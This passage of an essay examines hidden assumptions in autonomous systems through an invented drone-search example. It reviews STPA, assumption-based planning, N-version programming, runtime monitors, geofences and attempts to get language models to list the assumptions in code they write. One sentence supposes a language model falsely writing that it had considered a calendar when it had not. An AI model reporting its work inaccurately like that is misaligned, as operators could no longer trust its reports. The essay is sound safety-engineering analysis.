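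Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding*, make a related argument about AI agents that take the initiative, including those built on language models. Researchers usually treat such an agent's ignorance as uncertainty, meaning low confidence in its predictions or actions. That works only for variables the agent already represents. If the task frame (its goals, relevant factors and standard of success) leaves something out, low uncertainty may only be "confidence conditioned on an impoverished model of what matters". If the drones were 95% confident in a count of forty vehicles, for example, that would be no evidence that the operator needed a count.

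Their paper classifies published systems by the kinds of ignorance they can handle. It rates planning agents that use tools as able to handle known gaps but not unrecognised ones, and systems that ask users clarifying questions as partly able to handle unrecognised gaps. These ratings are the authors' own and don't come from testing the systems, and their main concern is assistants that help users notice gaps in the users' own understanding. Acting early can also remove the evidence of a mistake. If low-flying drones scatter the market, for example, a second pass would find an empty road and seem to confirm that nothing unusual was happening.

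### Saying that nothing else is abnormal

McCarthy offered a way of living with the qualification problem, and it answers part of the pessimists' case. Instead of writing every condition into the rule, a programmer can write that a boat will cross the river unless something prevents it. The program then uses circumscription, which lets it conjecture that the only things with a certain property are those the known facts require to have it. If P is the property and A(P) is what the program has on record about it, McCarthy's formula is

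A(Φ) ∧ ∀*x*(Φ(*x*) → P(*x*)) → ∀*x*(P(*x*) → Φ(*x*))

Here Φ is any candidate for a narrower version of P. If Φ fits the same facts and covers nothing outside P, the program may infer that P covers nothing outside Φ. For instance, if the facts are only that A, B and C are blocks, it may infer that there are no other blocks.

For the drones, P could be "prevents the search". The facts might be that wind above the limit and a low battery each prevent it. If neither applies this morning, a Φ that covers nothing fits the facts, and the program concludes that nothing prevents the search. *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1984) bases a later version on minimising the abnormality of different aspects of a situation.

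Circumscription therefore lets a system state an assumption that would otherwise be hidden in its rules of inference. A preview could include the line "nothing else about this situation is abnormal", which gives the operator a specific claim to dispute. An operator who knows about the market can enter it as something that prevents the search, and the program will withdraw its conclusion without anyone rewriting the original rule.

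It can't detect the market, though, and McCarthy didn't claim it could. He calls the conclusion a conjecture because it is right only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. A cautious program might look for more facts before acting on it. The result also depends on which properties the programmer chose to represent. If nothing in the software connects markets with searches, "nothing else is abnormal" appears on market day as it does on any other day.

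### Adding concepts after something unexpected

The proof about unawareness describes an agent at one moment, but an agent's vocabulary can grow. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that grows barley. It has learned which grain and fertiliser to use, but then a harvest comes out deformed. A neighbouring farmer explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. The agent had no variable for the fungus and no action for applying fungicide, so it has to add both and then learn how they relate to everything else.

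Before that, it chose the action *a* with the highest expected reward, given its observations *e*:

EU(*a* | *e*) = Σₛ Pr(*s* | *a*, *e*) · R(*s*)

Each term in the sum is the probability of an outcome *s* that the agent can describe, multiplied by that outcome's reward R(*s*). If the agent has no variable for fungus, none of the terms accounts for it, so the calculation can produce a clear best action with no sign of trouble.

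Innes and colleagues' agent can revise its whole model, including the variables, the causal links between them and the rewards. In simulations on randomly generated problems, it learned the best policy even when it started without variables critical to success. This is good evidence against the view that a program can never move beyond the categories it began with.

The agent relied on an outside expert for this. As Innes and colleagues point out, it would be unlikely to discover fungus or fungicide just by planting more crops. Their expert knows the complete problem and always gives sincere, competent and relevant advice. A drone operator can't expect that much from a phone call. They also assume that the agent's first set of variables is incomplete but not wrong. The market fits that assumption, but the tents don't, because the software already had a category for villages and that category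 was wrong.

Learning can also come too late. The barley agent learned about the fungus after losing much of a harvest, but a drone operator needs the warning before the first flight. Learning would help more on later flights, especially if engineers copied the new variable to every vehicle in the fleet.

### Useful lists and unused concepts

The most practical reply to the pessimists is that a list can be useful without being complete. I think this is right, and none of the arguments above contradicts it. They show that something may always be missing, but not how much or how often it matters. A list that missed one serious problem in a thousand flights and a list that missed one in three would be equally incomplete under these arguments.

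The proof also depends on what "aware" means, and it works best for software that lacks a concept entirely. Halpern and Rêgo mention another reading, in which an agent is aware of a sentence if it can compute within a given time whether the sentence is true. A chess player may understand every rule, be unable to work out in one minute whether a position is won, and easily know that she can't. On this reading she is aware of "I am unaware of *q*" without being aware of *q*, so step 3 of the proof fails. Halpern and Rêgo accept that the premise about parts doesn't seem appropriate for a computational notion of awareness.

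The premise about parts also fails for a system that has a concept but doesn't use it. A commuter who waits for a weekday bus on a public holiday knows what a holiday is, and one question would expose her assumption. Similarly, software with a calendar could record which data its planner consulted and report "calendar not consulted". The proof would rule out naming that specific omission if awareness of the label required the planner to have considered the calendar's contents, but awareness of the label doesn't require that.

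The premise about truth can also fail. A language model might write that it had taken the calendar into account when it hadn't. A false statement isn't knowledge, so step 4 doesn't apply. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a language model listing an assumption it has overlooked, but it doesn't show that the model's list would be accurate either. How well language models do this in practice has to be tested by experiment.

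A system that has the concepts still faces the qualification problem. If its vocabulary is very large, any one plan will leave most of it unused, so a full report of what the system hadn't considered would be far too long to read. Something would have to select the entries that matter for that plan. The moon and the market would both be on the full report. A shorter report for six drones in daylight could sensibly omit the moon, but the designers of the radar at Thule needed to see it listed.

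## The case for people outside the system finding its assumptions

Halpern and Rêgo's proof does not rule out somebody else supplying the missing concept, as anyone who shops at the market could for the drones. On this view, people should search for the assumptions the software doesn't represent, using its own list as a starting point. These people include the designers, testers and commanders who can examine the system before a mission, and anybody they can find who knows the place.

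Supporters need to show only that people can find some assumptions the software can't, and that a method helps them do this better than looking over the preview without one.

### Writing down what connects the software to the world

Requirements engineering is the part of software development that works out what a system is for. In "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson separated three sorts of statement that engineers often run together. A requirement (R) describes what people want to be true in the world. A specification (S) describes what the machine must do. Domain assumptions (D) describe how the world behaves whatever the machine does. The requirement should follow from the other two:

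S, D ⊢ R

Zave writes that for requirements, the environment isn't the most important thing but "the only thing". A reviewer therefore writes R without mentioning the software, writes down what the software does, and asks what else would have to be true for the second to guarantee the first. For the search of the road, this might give:

- R: the operator learns of every vehicle that uses the road this morning.
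- S: each drone flies its stretch once and reports every vehicle its camera picks up.
- D: every vehicle that uses the road this morning is on it, in view, when a drone passes.

Nobody would accept assumption D once it was written down. The reviewer has found the one-pass default without suspecting it beforehand. Writing D down gives someone a sentence to check, though it doesn't make D true.

The method fails if the reviewer borrows the software's vocabulary. If R is just "the drones search the road", and "search" means what the programmer meant by it, S satisfies R and there is no gap to find. Zave and Jackson guard against this with designations. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* defines a designation as an informal description of what a basic term refers to in the environment. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of research in the field, cites them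 for the related warning that vague or abstract terms lead to misreadings. Writing a designation for "village" would have made somebody decide whether a camp counts as one.

### Working backwards from harm to the tents

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the harm people want to avoid and works back towards the software. It doesn't assume that anything has broken, so it suits the case of the six drones, where every part worked as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps.

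The first step is to name the losses and the hazards that lead to them. A loss is anything unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system. The drones' designers might list harm to residents and the operator's failure to find out whether vehicles are using the road. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions, such as a drone flying low over a place where people live. The handbook tells analysts to describe hazards at the level of the whole system, without naming components. "A drone crosses the software's boundary" would therefore be a poor description, and by avoiding it the analyst already moves away from the software's category.

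The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. The operator gives orders to the planner, the planner sends routes to the drones, and the drones send back their positions and camera images. The planner also holds data about the district, mostly from the map. Leveson and Thomas call such data the controller's process model, or its beliefs.

In the third step the analyst takes each command and asks how it could be dangerous. The handbook gives four possibilities:

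1. The controller doesn't give the command.
2. It gives the command.
3. It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. It stops the command too soon or continues it too long.

The second possibility gives "the planner sends a drone on a low route when people are living beneath it". The handbook requires the "when" clause to describe the actual state of the world, not the controller's model of it. The analyst can't write "when the route crosses the village boundary", because the boundary only marks where the planner's model places people.

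The fourth step is to work out why the controller would do this. One reason is a process model that doesn't match reality. In the handbook's running example, an aircraft's automatic brakes may fail to engage after landing because the wheel-speed reading drops briefly to zero while the anti-skid system is working, so the controller treats the aircraft as stopped. A process model can go wrong because the information it depends on is false, is misread or ignored by the controller, doesn't arrive when needed, or was never provided by the design.

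The drones' planner wrongly assumes that nobody lives beneath the route. Its map shows buildings, but the design gives it no information about people who live anywhere else. If the designers asked someone who knows the district whether anybody lives outside a mapped building, they would learn about the camp. They could then have the software ask the operator to mark any camps, or have the drones fly higher everywhere. At the least, the preview could include the line "nobody lives outside the mapped buildings: not checked".

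STPA would probably find the single pass too, since "stops too soon" is one of its prompts. It might find the market crowd if the analysts had worded the hazard as flying low over people, rather than over places where people live. It would still miss the useless count, because the drones counted forty vehicles correctly, no command was unsafe, and the operator did learn that vehicles were using the road. Somebody would have had to list another loss, such as the operator mistaking shoppers for the traffic being sought, because STPA can only trace routes to losses people have thought of.

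Leveson and Thomas call STPA's four types of unsafe command provably complete, and they report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, plus many more, with less effort. But they developed STPA, and the handbook leaves the details of those comparisons to workshop presentations. A complete set of types also doesn't guarantee a complete set of "when" clauses, which is where the tents belonged. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure for the last step, partly to help newcomers who get stuck and partly to expose gaps in the scenarios.

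### Asking what a finished plan depends on

An STPA study is worth the effort for a system that many people will use for years, but a commander reviewing one plan needs a lighter method. One option is assumption-based planning, which the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army and which starts from an existing plan. People carry it out by reading documents and questioning the planners, so it has little in common with Pellier and Fiorino's software planner of the same name.

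*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes five steps. Reviewers first look for important assumptions, those whose failure would significantly change the plan. They then pick out the vulnerable ones, which a plausible event could overturn within the period the plan covers. For each of these, they define signposts (events that would show the assumption failing), shaping actions (which help it to hold) and hedging actions (which prepare for its failure).

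Suppose the reviewers of the drone flight identify the assumption that traffic on the road will be ordinary. This assumption is important because a crowd would change the routes or the day, and it is vulnerable if the district has markets or funerals. Carts on the road at dawn might be a signpost. Moving the flight to a quieter day would be a shaping action, and preparing a higher set of routes would be a hedge.

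But the reviewers first have to identify that assumption. Dewar and colleagues suggest looking for places where the plan makes a real choice, then asking what facts about the world would make that choice right. An army that says it will stress offensive operations has made a choice, but one that says it will produce the highest-quality soldiers hasn't, because no army would aim for bad ones. In the drone plan, flying at ten in the morning is a choice, and asking why ten is a good time leads fairly quickly to the question of who else is on the road then.

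When the RAND team applied the method to a draft Army concept for future warfare, it and the concept's writers agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. The team later reviewed a published sample of them and judged that only the implicit ones were arguably important. One explicit assumption was that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces, but the plan would have been the same if it didn't. One implicit assumption was that American long-range weapons would be effective, and if they weren't, the concept was in serious trouble. This is some of the most direct evidence that unlisted assumptions can matter more than listed ones, but the sample comes from a single case, and the people who judged importance had invented the method.

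Dewar's later book, *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), gives a reason to show people even an incomplete list of assumptions. He recommends presenting the list with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", because a fresh reader will then want to add anything that seems obvious but is missing. He says some of the most critical implicit assumptions turn up this way. A plan preview could easily include the same sentence, and it would be more useful than a general warning that something may be missing, provided someone other than the usual operator reads it.

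Dewar says a typical application of the method finds at least one or two implicit assumptions that are both important and vulnerable. He concedes that the number of surprises it has prevented is hard to measure, and that planners can't identify every way a plan could fail. According to the 1993 report, too, nobody can know when the list is complete, so the exercise is repeated and the list grows with each planning cycle.

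That works better for an army planning up to thirty years ahead than for an operator with twenty minutes to carry out an order. For the operator, most of the search for assumptions would have to happen before the order arrives and concentrate on the software's standing routines. RAND traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making, and the "search" routine is a fair example.

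### Watching for situations the software can't tell apart

Documents and interviews reveal only what somebody thinks to discuss. Testers can also watch the system work and note when they would have done something different.

A system acts on its representation of a situation rather than on the situation itself. Write φ(*s*) for the way it represents situation *s*, and π for the rule that turns a representation into an action. If two situations look the same to the system, it has to treat them the same way:

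φ(*s*₁) = φ(*s*₂) implies π(φ(*s*₁)) = π(φ(*s*₂))

The drones' software classifies both an empty field and a field full of tents as open ground, so the planner routes drones low over either. A person standing by the field can see the tents and recognize that the low route is wrong there, which the software can't detect.

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, studies this problem in agents that learn by trial and error, often in a simulator that leaves out features of the real environment. An observer who can see those features demonstrates the task or corrects the agent, and the researchers link this feedback to the situation as the agent represents it. If a tester approves seventeen low flights over "open ground" and objects to three, the conflict may mean that the category omits a difference that matters.

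The observer doesn't need to know in advance what the difference is, or even be able to name it. This partly answers Smith's objection to simulation, because the market appears on a real road without anyone having to add it.

Observers can notice a troublesome situation only if it occurs while they are watching, though. If it occurs on one morning in fifty, the chance that twenty randomly chosen test flights all miss it is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Twenty flights on random mornings would all miss a weekly market only about 5% of the time, but they would always miss it if the team tested only on Mondays and the market was on Thursdays. Military systems are especially exposed to differences between their training data and the places where they operate, which is the subject of Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns* (2021) for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. Test ranges rarely have villagers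 on them, and an opponent has an incentive to create conditions that the testers never saw.

### Twenty-seven programs and some shared mistakes

All of this assumes a reviewer will notice what the designer missed. An experiment from the 1980s gives some reason to doubt that. It tested N-version programming, in which several people separately write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The expected benefit depends on the versions failing independently. If two programs each fail once in a thousand uses, and their failures are unrelated, both should fail on the same use only once in a million.

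In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson (Leveson later co-wrote the STPA handbook) asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

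Individually the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst gave correct results on 99% of the tests. To see whether the failures were independent, Knight and Leveson took each program's failure rate *p* and calculated the chance that no program would fail on a given test:

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

They calculated P₁, the chance that exactly one program would fail, in a similar way. The chance of two or more failing together is then 1 − P₀ − P₁, which for these programs works out to about 126 of the million tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight failed at once.

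Some of the shared faults look very much like unlisted assumptions. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which would be true with unlimited precision, but the computer rounded its numbers. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot about 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

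Algirdas Avizienis, a proponent of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students objected to the experiment over several years. They called the programming process casual, the problem too small and the testing inadequate, and said that more disciplined studies at UCLA had got different results. In one of these studies, the team removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

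Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* is irritable but mostly convincing. Knight and Leveson point out that the UCLA team had counted identical faults, whereas independence concerns whether programs fail on the same input, which quite different faults can cause. The supposedly casual programs failed 0.07% of the time on average, against 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though Knight and Leveson allow that the UCLA test cases may have been harder. The UCLA specification was longer because it told programmers how to do much of the work, which left them less room to differ. One of the critics was also on a NASA-led team that, according to the reply, reached the same conclusion about independence with 20 programs. That team published its work as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

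The critics were right that students writing short programs differ from an aerospace company. Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their result applied to one problem and might not extend to others. They also never claimed that extra versions were useless. In their tests, a single program failed about 700 times in a million on average, while a vote among three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once.

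### Choosing reviewers who know something else

A second reviewer, like a second version, probably helps, but less than if the two made mistakes independently. Suppose a designer overlooks one serious assumption in ten, and so does a reviewer. If their oversights were unrelated, one assumption in a hundred would get past both. If the reviewer also overlooks half of what the designer overlooked, one in twenty would.

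The experiment may understate the problem of missing concepts. All 27 students worked from the same specification, as did the reference program's author. If the specification had left out something about real missiles, every program would have left it out too, and all of them would have passed the tests. The tents and the market are omissions of this kind. Knight and Leveson also suspect that whoever writes the test cases is likely to make the same mistakes as the programmers, and they cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind shared failures.

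Choosing reviewers with a different background doesn't guarantee that they will notice what the designers missed. Knight and Leveson's programmers had varied backgrounds and still made some of the same mistakes. Those with degrees had studied mathematics, astronomy, biology and management science, among other subjects. The two universities were 3,000 miles apart, yet the shared faults involved programs from both. A programmer with more than ten years' professional experience had faults that coincided with those of a student who had none. The shared faults reflected a weak grasp of the geometry and of how computers round numbers, so a numerical analyst would have been a better reviewer than another good programmer. For the drones, somebody who has driven the road would probably be more useful than a drone engineer from another company.

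Someone who knows very little can help as well. According to a University of Waterloo summary, Berry's 1995 study *The Importance of Ignorance in Requirements Engineering* found that a team needs people who are ignorant of the subject as well as experts. The ignorant ask the "stupid" questions that expose what the experts take for granted, and the experts answer them. For example, a newcomer might ask what counts as a village, which an experienced drone engineer has long since stopped asking.

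Cheaper software development has revived interest in whether separate versions of a program fail independently. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun generating many versions of a program with language models. Anyone who has a second model review the first one's plan relies on a similar assumption of independence. Measuring independence directly would best settle the question, but that isn't always possible. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail.

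Military users may also be unable to ask the best reviewer. If they phone a shopkeeper about traffic on the north road, the shopkeeper learns that somebody is interested in that road. A commander might instead ask a liaison officer or a soldier who served in the district last year. Either would probably know about the market, but might not know about the tents, which may have gone up last week.

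## The case for checks and limits that do not depend on the list

If the tents went up last week, the map doesn't show them, and neither the designers nor a soldier who left the district last year would know about them. On this view, the software, its designers and everyone they consult will always miss some assumptions. A programme should therefore put part of its effort into safeguards that work even when nobody has identified the assumption. Some safeguards monitor how the task is going, and others restrict what the vehicles can do, so that a bad plan causes less damage.

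### Progress checkers

A progress checker measures how far a task has got, for example by the distance covered or the time since the last completed step. Many different faults slow a robot down, so one progress checker can respond to causes that nobody listed. Cao and colleagues call it "a sort of catch all checker". To compare progress checkers with assumption checkers within assumption-alignment tracking, they changed the conditions partway through a task. For each trial they forecast success three times, using the assumption checkers alone, the progress checkers alone, and both together.

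In one trial, a simulated robot had to reach a goal in a grid maze within set limits on steps and collisions. At step 15 the researchers added walls, but the robot kept using its old map. One assumption checker compared the squares around the robot with the map and detected the change at step 16. The assumption-based forecast dropped, but it recovered after step 18 because the robot was still getting closer to the goal. From about step 29 the robot repeatedly hit a wall. No assumption checker covered collisions, and the assumption-based forecast didn't respond to them until step 36. The progress-based forecast hadn't responded to the new walls at all, but it fell sharply once the collisions began because one of the progress checkers counted them.

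That checker's designers still had to think of collisions when they defined success, but they didn't have to predict what would cause one. The count would have risen in the same way if a motor had failed.

In another trial, a real robot arm had 300 seconds to arrange nine blocks on a table. For the first 60 seconds, a person moved each block before the arm could grasp it. The arm would have failed if this had continued, yet the assumption-based predictor forecast success throughout those 60 seconds. The progress-based predictor began forecasting failure after 30 to 40 seconds. The designers had listed the assumption that nothing else moves the blocks and had written a checker for it, but the checker malfunctioned. The training runs also hadn't included this kind of interference. The trial is therefore good evidence that a progress-based predictor can make up for a broken assumption checker,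 but weaker evidence that it can make up for an assumption missing from the list.

Progress checkers did worse in other trials. In one, a navigation robot drove normally for 60 seconds before the researchers added camera noise. The assumption-based forecast fell at once, but the progress-based one took a long time to adjust because the robot had done so well until then. In another, the researchers damaged a wheel so badly that the robot drove in circles. The assumption checkers detected the violations, but all three forecasts remained too optimistic for a long time because the fault was more severe than any in the training data. Each result comes from a single run, so these trials don't show how often either type of checker would fail.

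A progress checker for the six drones would probably measure how much of the road they had covered. On market day it would reach 100% on schedule, because it would use the software's definition of a search. It would be more useful to test something closer to what the operator wanted, for example by having a friendly vehicle pull out onto the road at a random time and seeing whether the drones report it. If they didn't, that would reveal the problem with flying only one pass, even if nobody had suspected it.

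### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A monitor can also look for signs that conditions differ from those the robot has met before. The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that robots will inevitably meet such conditions, because nobody can control real-world settings perfectly. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), monitors offer weaker guarantees of good behavior than formal proofs do, but work on larger systems.

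*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) presents FIPER, a monitor for robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. FIPER scores how unfamiliar the robot's observations are by comparing the outputs of two neural networks. The first network has fixed, random settings, and the second learns to reproduce its output on observations from successful runs. The two outputs nearly match on familiar observations and tend to differ on unfamiliar ones, so the size of the difference is the novelty score. Robots can often handle a brief oddity, so FIPER combines these scores over a short period instead of reacting to each one. It also measures uncertainty in the robot's choice of action.

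FIPER needs only a few successful runs for training and calibration, and no examples of failure. A similar detector trained on flights over empty fields might well flag a field of tents, even though the software had no category for camps. It might also flag a harmless field of sunflowers. If its training data included low flights over camps that somebody had recorded as successes, the tents would count as familiar.

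Another method compares what the robot observes with what its model predicted. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* uses a surprise index, which adds up the probabilities of all outcomes less likely than the one observed:

SI(*e*) = Σ π(*x*), over every outcome *x* with π(*x*) < π(*e*)

Here *e* is the observed outcome and π gives the model's probabilities. Low values mean greater surprise. Suppose the drones' software had these (invented) predictions for the number of vehicles on the road:

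| Vehicles | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 60% |
| 6–10 | 30% |
| 11–20 | 8% |
| 21–30 | 1.5% |
| more than 30 | 0.5% |

A count of 15 would have an index of 0.015 + 0.005 = 0.02. The forty vehicles on market day would have an index of 0, the most surprising value possible. With a threshold of 0.05, either count would trigger a new assessment, so the operator could get a hint of the market even though the software has no representation of markets.

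But the index covers only the quantities a designer has chosen to monitor, so the vehicle count would have to be one of them. The new assessment also comes from simulating the rest of the task with the same model of the world. If that model omits markets, the new assessment could be as confident as the old one. The display should therefore show the operator the surprising count along with the new assessment.

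### Limits enforced apart from the planner

A warning helps only if somebody acts on it, whereas a limit can prevent harm before anyone notices a problem. A commander can limit where the vehicles go, how long they stay out, how low they fly and what they may do without permission. These limits should still hold when the planner is wrong, so something other than the planner has to enforce them. Stevens and Atkins (2016) describe an independent geofence (a system that keeps a drone inside or outside a given area) as having its own sensors, processor and software, which they acknowledge adds to the cost of the aircraft.

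Young, Dill and colleagues describe in *SAFEGUARD* a NASA device that enforces limits on area, altitude and speed independently of the drone's autopilot. It can use a second source of position data in case satellite navigation fails. The device uses the drone's current motion and aerodynamics to calculate ε, the farthest the drone could travel after a shutdown. It places a "terminate" line at distance ε from the boundary and a warning line at distance ρε, where ρ is greater than 1. If ε is 40 metres and ρ is 1.5, the device warns the autopilot 60 metres from the boundary. If the drone continues to the 40-metre line, the device can cut the motors or open a parachute, and the drone should still come down on the permitted side.

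Separate equipment doesn't help if the boundary is in the wrong place. If the designers copied the village boundary from the planner's map, the device would reliably keep the drones away from the houses but let them fly low over the tents, repeating the planner's ontology mismatch. Young and colleagues identify boundary data as the most complex of the constraints loaded before flight and the most vulnerable to errors. They rely on aviation standards that require the data to be accurate, timely and complete enough for its intended use. Those checks could catch an old map, but a current map of every building would probably pass if the request had covered only buildings.

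*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), a paper on AI agents in electricity grids, notes that two established designs for safety monitors assume the monitor observes the system's true state. A planner and a geofence that share a map have a more direct reason to fail together than Knight and Leveson's 27 programs did.

A limit that doesn't mention villages avoids the mismatch. A minimum altitude along the whole route would help protect people in the tents, at the market and anywhere else nobody had thought of. The pictures would be worse, and the drones might no longer be able to tell a cart from a van. But even a simple limit relies on assumptions. Cutting the motors over "open ground" assumes nobody is underneath, which would be false over the camp.

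Staying within limits doesn't make a mission successful either. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that drives safely but reaches a required checkpoint late or skips it. The proposed monitor rejects commands that would make the mission impossible to complete, for example by leaving too little time. In experiments, it improved mission success over monitors that enforced only the vehicle's safety limits. But someone has to specify the checkpoints, and a drone that passed every checkpoint on the road could still bring back the useless count of forty vehicles.

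### Acts that cannot be undone

The main objection to progress checkers is that they respond after the robot has acted. A delay of 30 or 40 seconds did no harm when the robot was arranging blocks, but a drone can't undo a shot, a dropped load or a low pass over a crowd. Novelty detection can also come too late if the drone is already above the tents when it first detects them.

Some monitors are designed to warn earlier. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk of an action before the robot carries it out. The method trains a visual detector on successful and failed runs, then trains a second model to predict how the detector would represent the scene after a proposed action. This should help with familiar kinds of failure. It may not help with the tents if the training runs included no camps, or if nobody had marked low flights over camps as failures.

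A limit can also take effect before the vehicle reaches it. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a system of this kind on a modified F-16 fighter jet. It needs a model of how the aircraft moves and a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. It also needs a function *h* that is zero or more whenever the aircraft is within its limits. From the current state *x*, the system simulates the backup manoeuvre for *T* seconds and calculates

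h_I(*x*) = min{ h_b(φ_b(*T*, *x*)), min h(φ_b(*θ*, *x*)) for 0 ≤ *θ* ≤ *T* }

The term φ_b(*θ*, *x*) is the predicted state after *θ* seconds of the backup manoeuvre. The function h_b is zero or more in a smaller set of states where the backup manoeuvre can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. If h_I(*x*) is zero or more, the aircraft can therefore still return to safety without breaking a limit on the way. As the aircraft nears the point where it could no longer do this, the system blends the pilot's commands with the backup manoeuvre and takes over fully if necessary.

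The team flew 14 test scenarios over five flights, with limits on altitude, g-force and area. The aircraft stayed within its limits in every test, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. This answers the objection well wherever somebody can write the limit as a function. That is easy for an altitude floor, but "don't disturb the market" would need a sensor or a map that could locate the market.

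For acts that can't be undone, the usual safeguard is to require separate approval. Before a drone fired, released a load or descended below a set height, its software would have to show the operator the current camera picture and request permission, even if the operator had already approved the plan. This requires another list, of the acts that need approval, but it is much easier to write than the list of assumptions because designers know what a vehicle can physically do, while nobody can list everything in a district that might matter.

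The designers would still have to decide which acts need the operator's approval. Flying low seems harmless, and usually is over an empty field. Requiring approval for every low descent would have given the operator a chance to see the tents, but it would also have produced requests about dozens of empty fields. The designers would also need to choose what the drone does if the radio link fails and a request gets no answer. Staying high and returning to base would be sensible for the road search, but might not be if the drones were escorting a convoy.

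### Estimating what the exercises have not shown

How strict these safeguards should be depends partly on how many surprises remain, meaning serious problems caused by assumptions nobody had listed. A team can roughly estimate this from its exercise records, even for kinds of surprise it has never seen. The data in the following examples are invented.

Suppose a team completes 100 exercises without a surprise. If each exercise independently has a probability π of producing one, the chance of seeing none is (1 − π)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of π that would make this chance exactly 5%:

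(1 − π)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

The surprise rate could therefore be as high as about 3%, or one exercise in 34, without making the clean record especially unlikely. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives the same formula for harm to patients in small trials. Medical researchers often use a shortcut, 3/*n*, called the rule of three. By that rule, the team would need about 3,000 exercises without a surprise to lower the bound to one in a thousand.

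*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises against relying on a count of zero without first asking how thoroughly anyone looked for problems. If a lorry leaves a barn after the drones have passed and nobody on the ground is counting lorries, the team will record the exercise as clean.

Once a team has seen some surprises, it can use the Good-Turing method, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applies it to software testing by treating each kind of program behaviour like a species that a biologist might discover. Suppose 200 exercises have revealed various kinds of surprise, six of which appeared in exactly one exercise each. The expected number of new kinds in the next exercise is then about

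6 / 200 = 0.03

Only those six count because they are the only kinds of surprise that would seem new if we set aside each exercise in turn and compared it with the other 199. A kind that appeared in twenty exercises would never seem new, because it would also appear in nineteen of the others.

An expected 0.03 new kinds per exercise adds up over a long programme. If three other kinds had appeared in exactly two exercises each, a formula from ecology would put the number of undiscovered kinds at no less than 6² / (2 × 3) = 6. If the number is six, another 200 exercises should reveal about four of them.

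Both methods depend on missions resembling exercises and on the chance of each surprise staying roughly constant. That chance may not stay constant if engineers change the software after every bad flight. Böhme points out that such estimates apply only to the situations the tests can produce, and that most automated testing tools don't vary conditions such as the current date. He notes that ecologists have the same problem, since a net may not trap species smaller than its mesh. A team could fly thousands of clean exercises on a test range and calculate a very low surprise rate, even though none of those flights was near a market.

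## Whether language models can state what programmed planners could not

Unlike a planner with no field for markets, a language model has been trained on text that mentions markets, camps and public holidays many times. Anyone can confirm this by asking it what might fill a country road with carts on a Thursday morning. The proof about unawareness therefore doesn't settle what such a model could list. If a model planned the six drones' flight and left the market out of its preview, it might have failed to apply a concept it has, or the market might have appeared in its reasoning but not in its answer.

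A model that never considers the market needs something to make it do so, whereas a model that considers it and leaves it out may only need a preview with a place for doubts. The two cases are hard to tell apart by inspecting the software. An engineer can search a planner's data for a calendar, but the information in a language model is spread over billions of numbers that nobody can search that way. The evidence has to come from watching what models do, and most of it so far concerns writing code or operating household devices.

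### Listing what a finished program assumes

AssumptionMiner, Wu's system for code that language models write, tries to list the assumptions in that code automatically. A user asks for a program in a sentence or two, and a model writes it. AssumptionMiner then gives the model the request and the finished program, and prompts it to list every design decision that the request didn't require, with a realistic alternative to each. The model returns these in a fixed format that includes a category, a reason, a confidence score and a severity rating, and the user can then change a decision on the list.

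One request was to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o's seven-line program returned the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers, stopped at the first pair it found, and returned an empty list if there was no pair. The user had asked for none of this. These are implicit defaults, like the drones' single pass over the road.

Wu tested the method on 180 short programming tasks with 676 assumptions between them, a mean of 3.8 per task, although the programs averaged only about eleven lines. The score is F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's listed assumptions that match a reference list, and recall is the share of the reference list that the model found:

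F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

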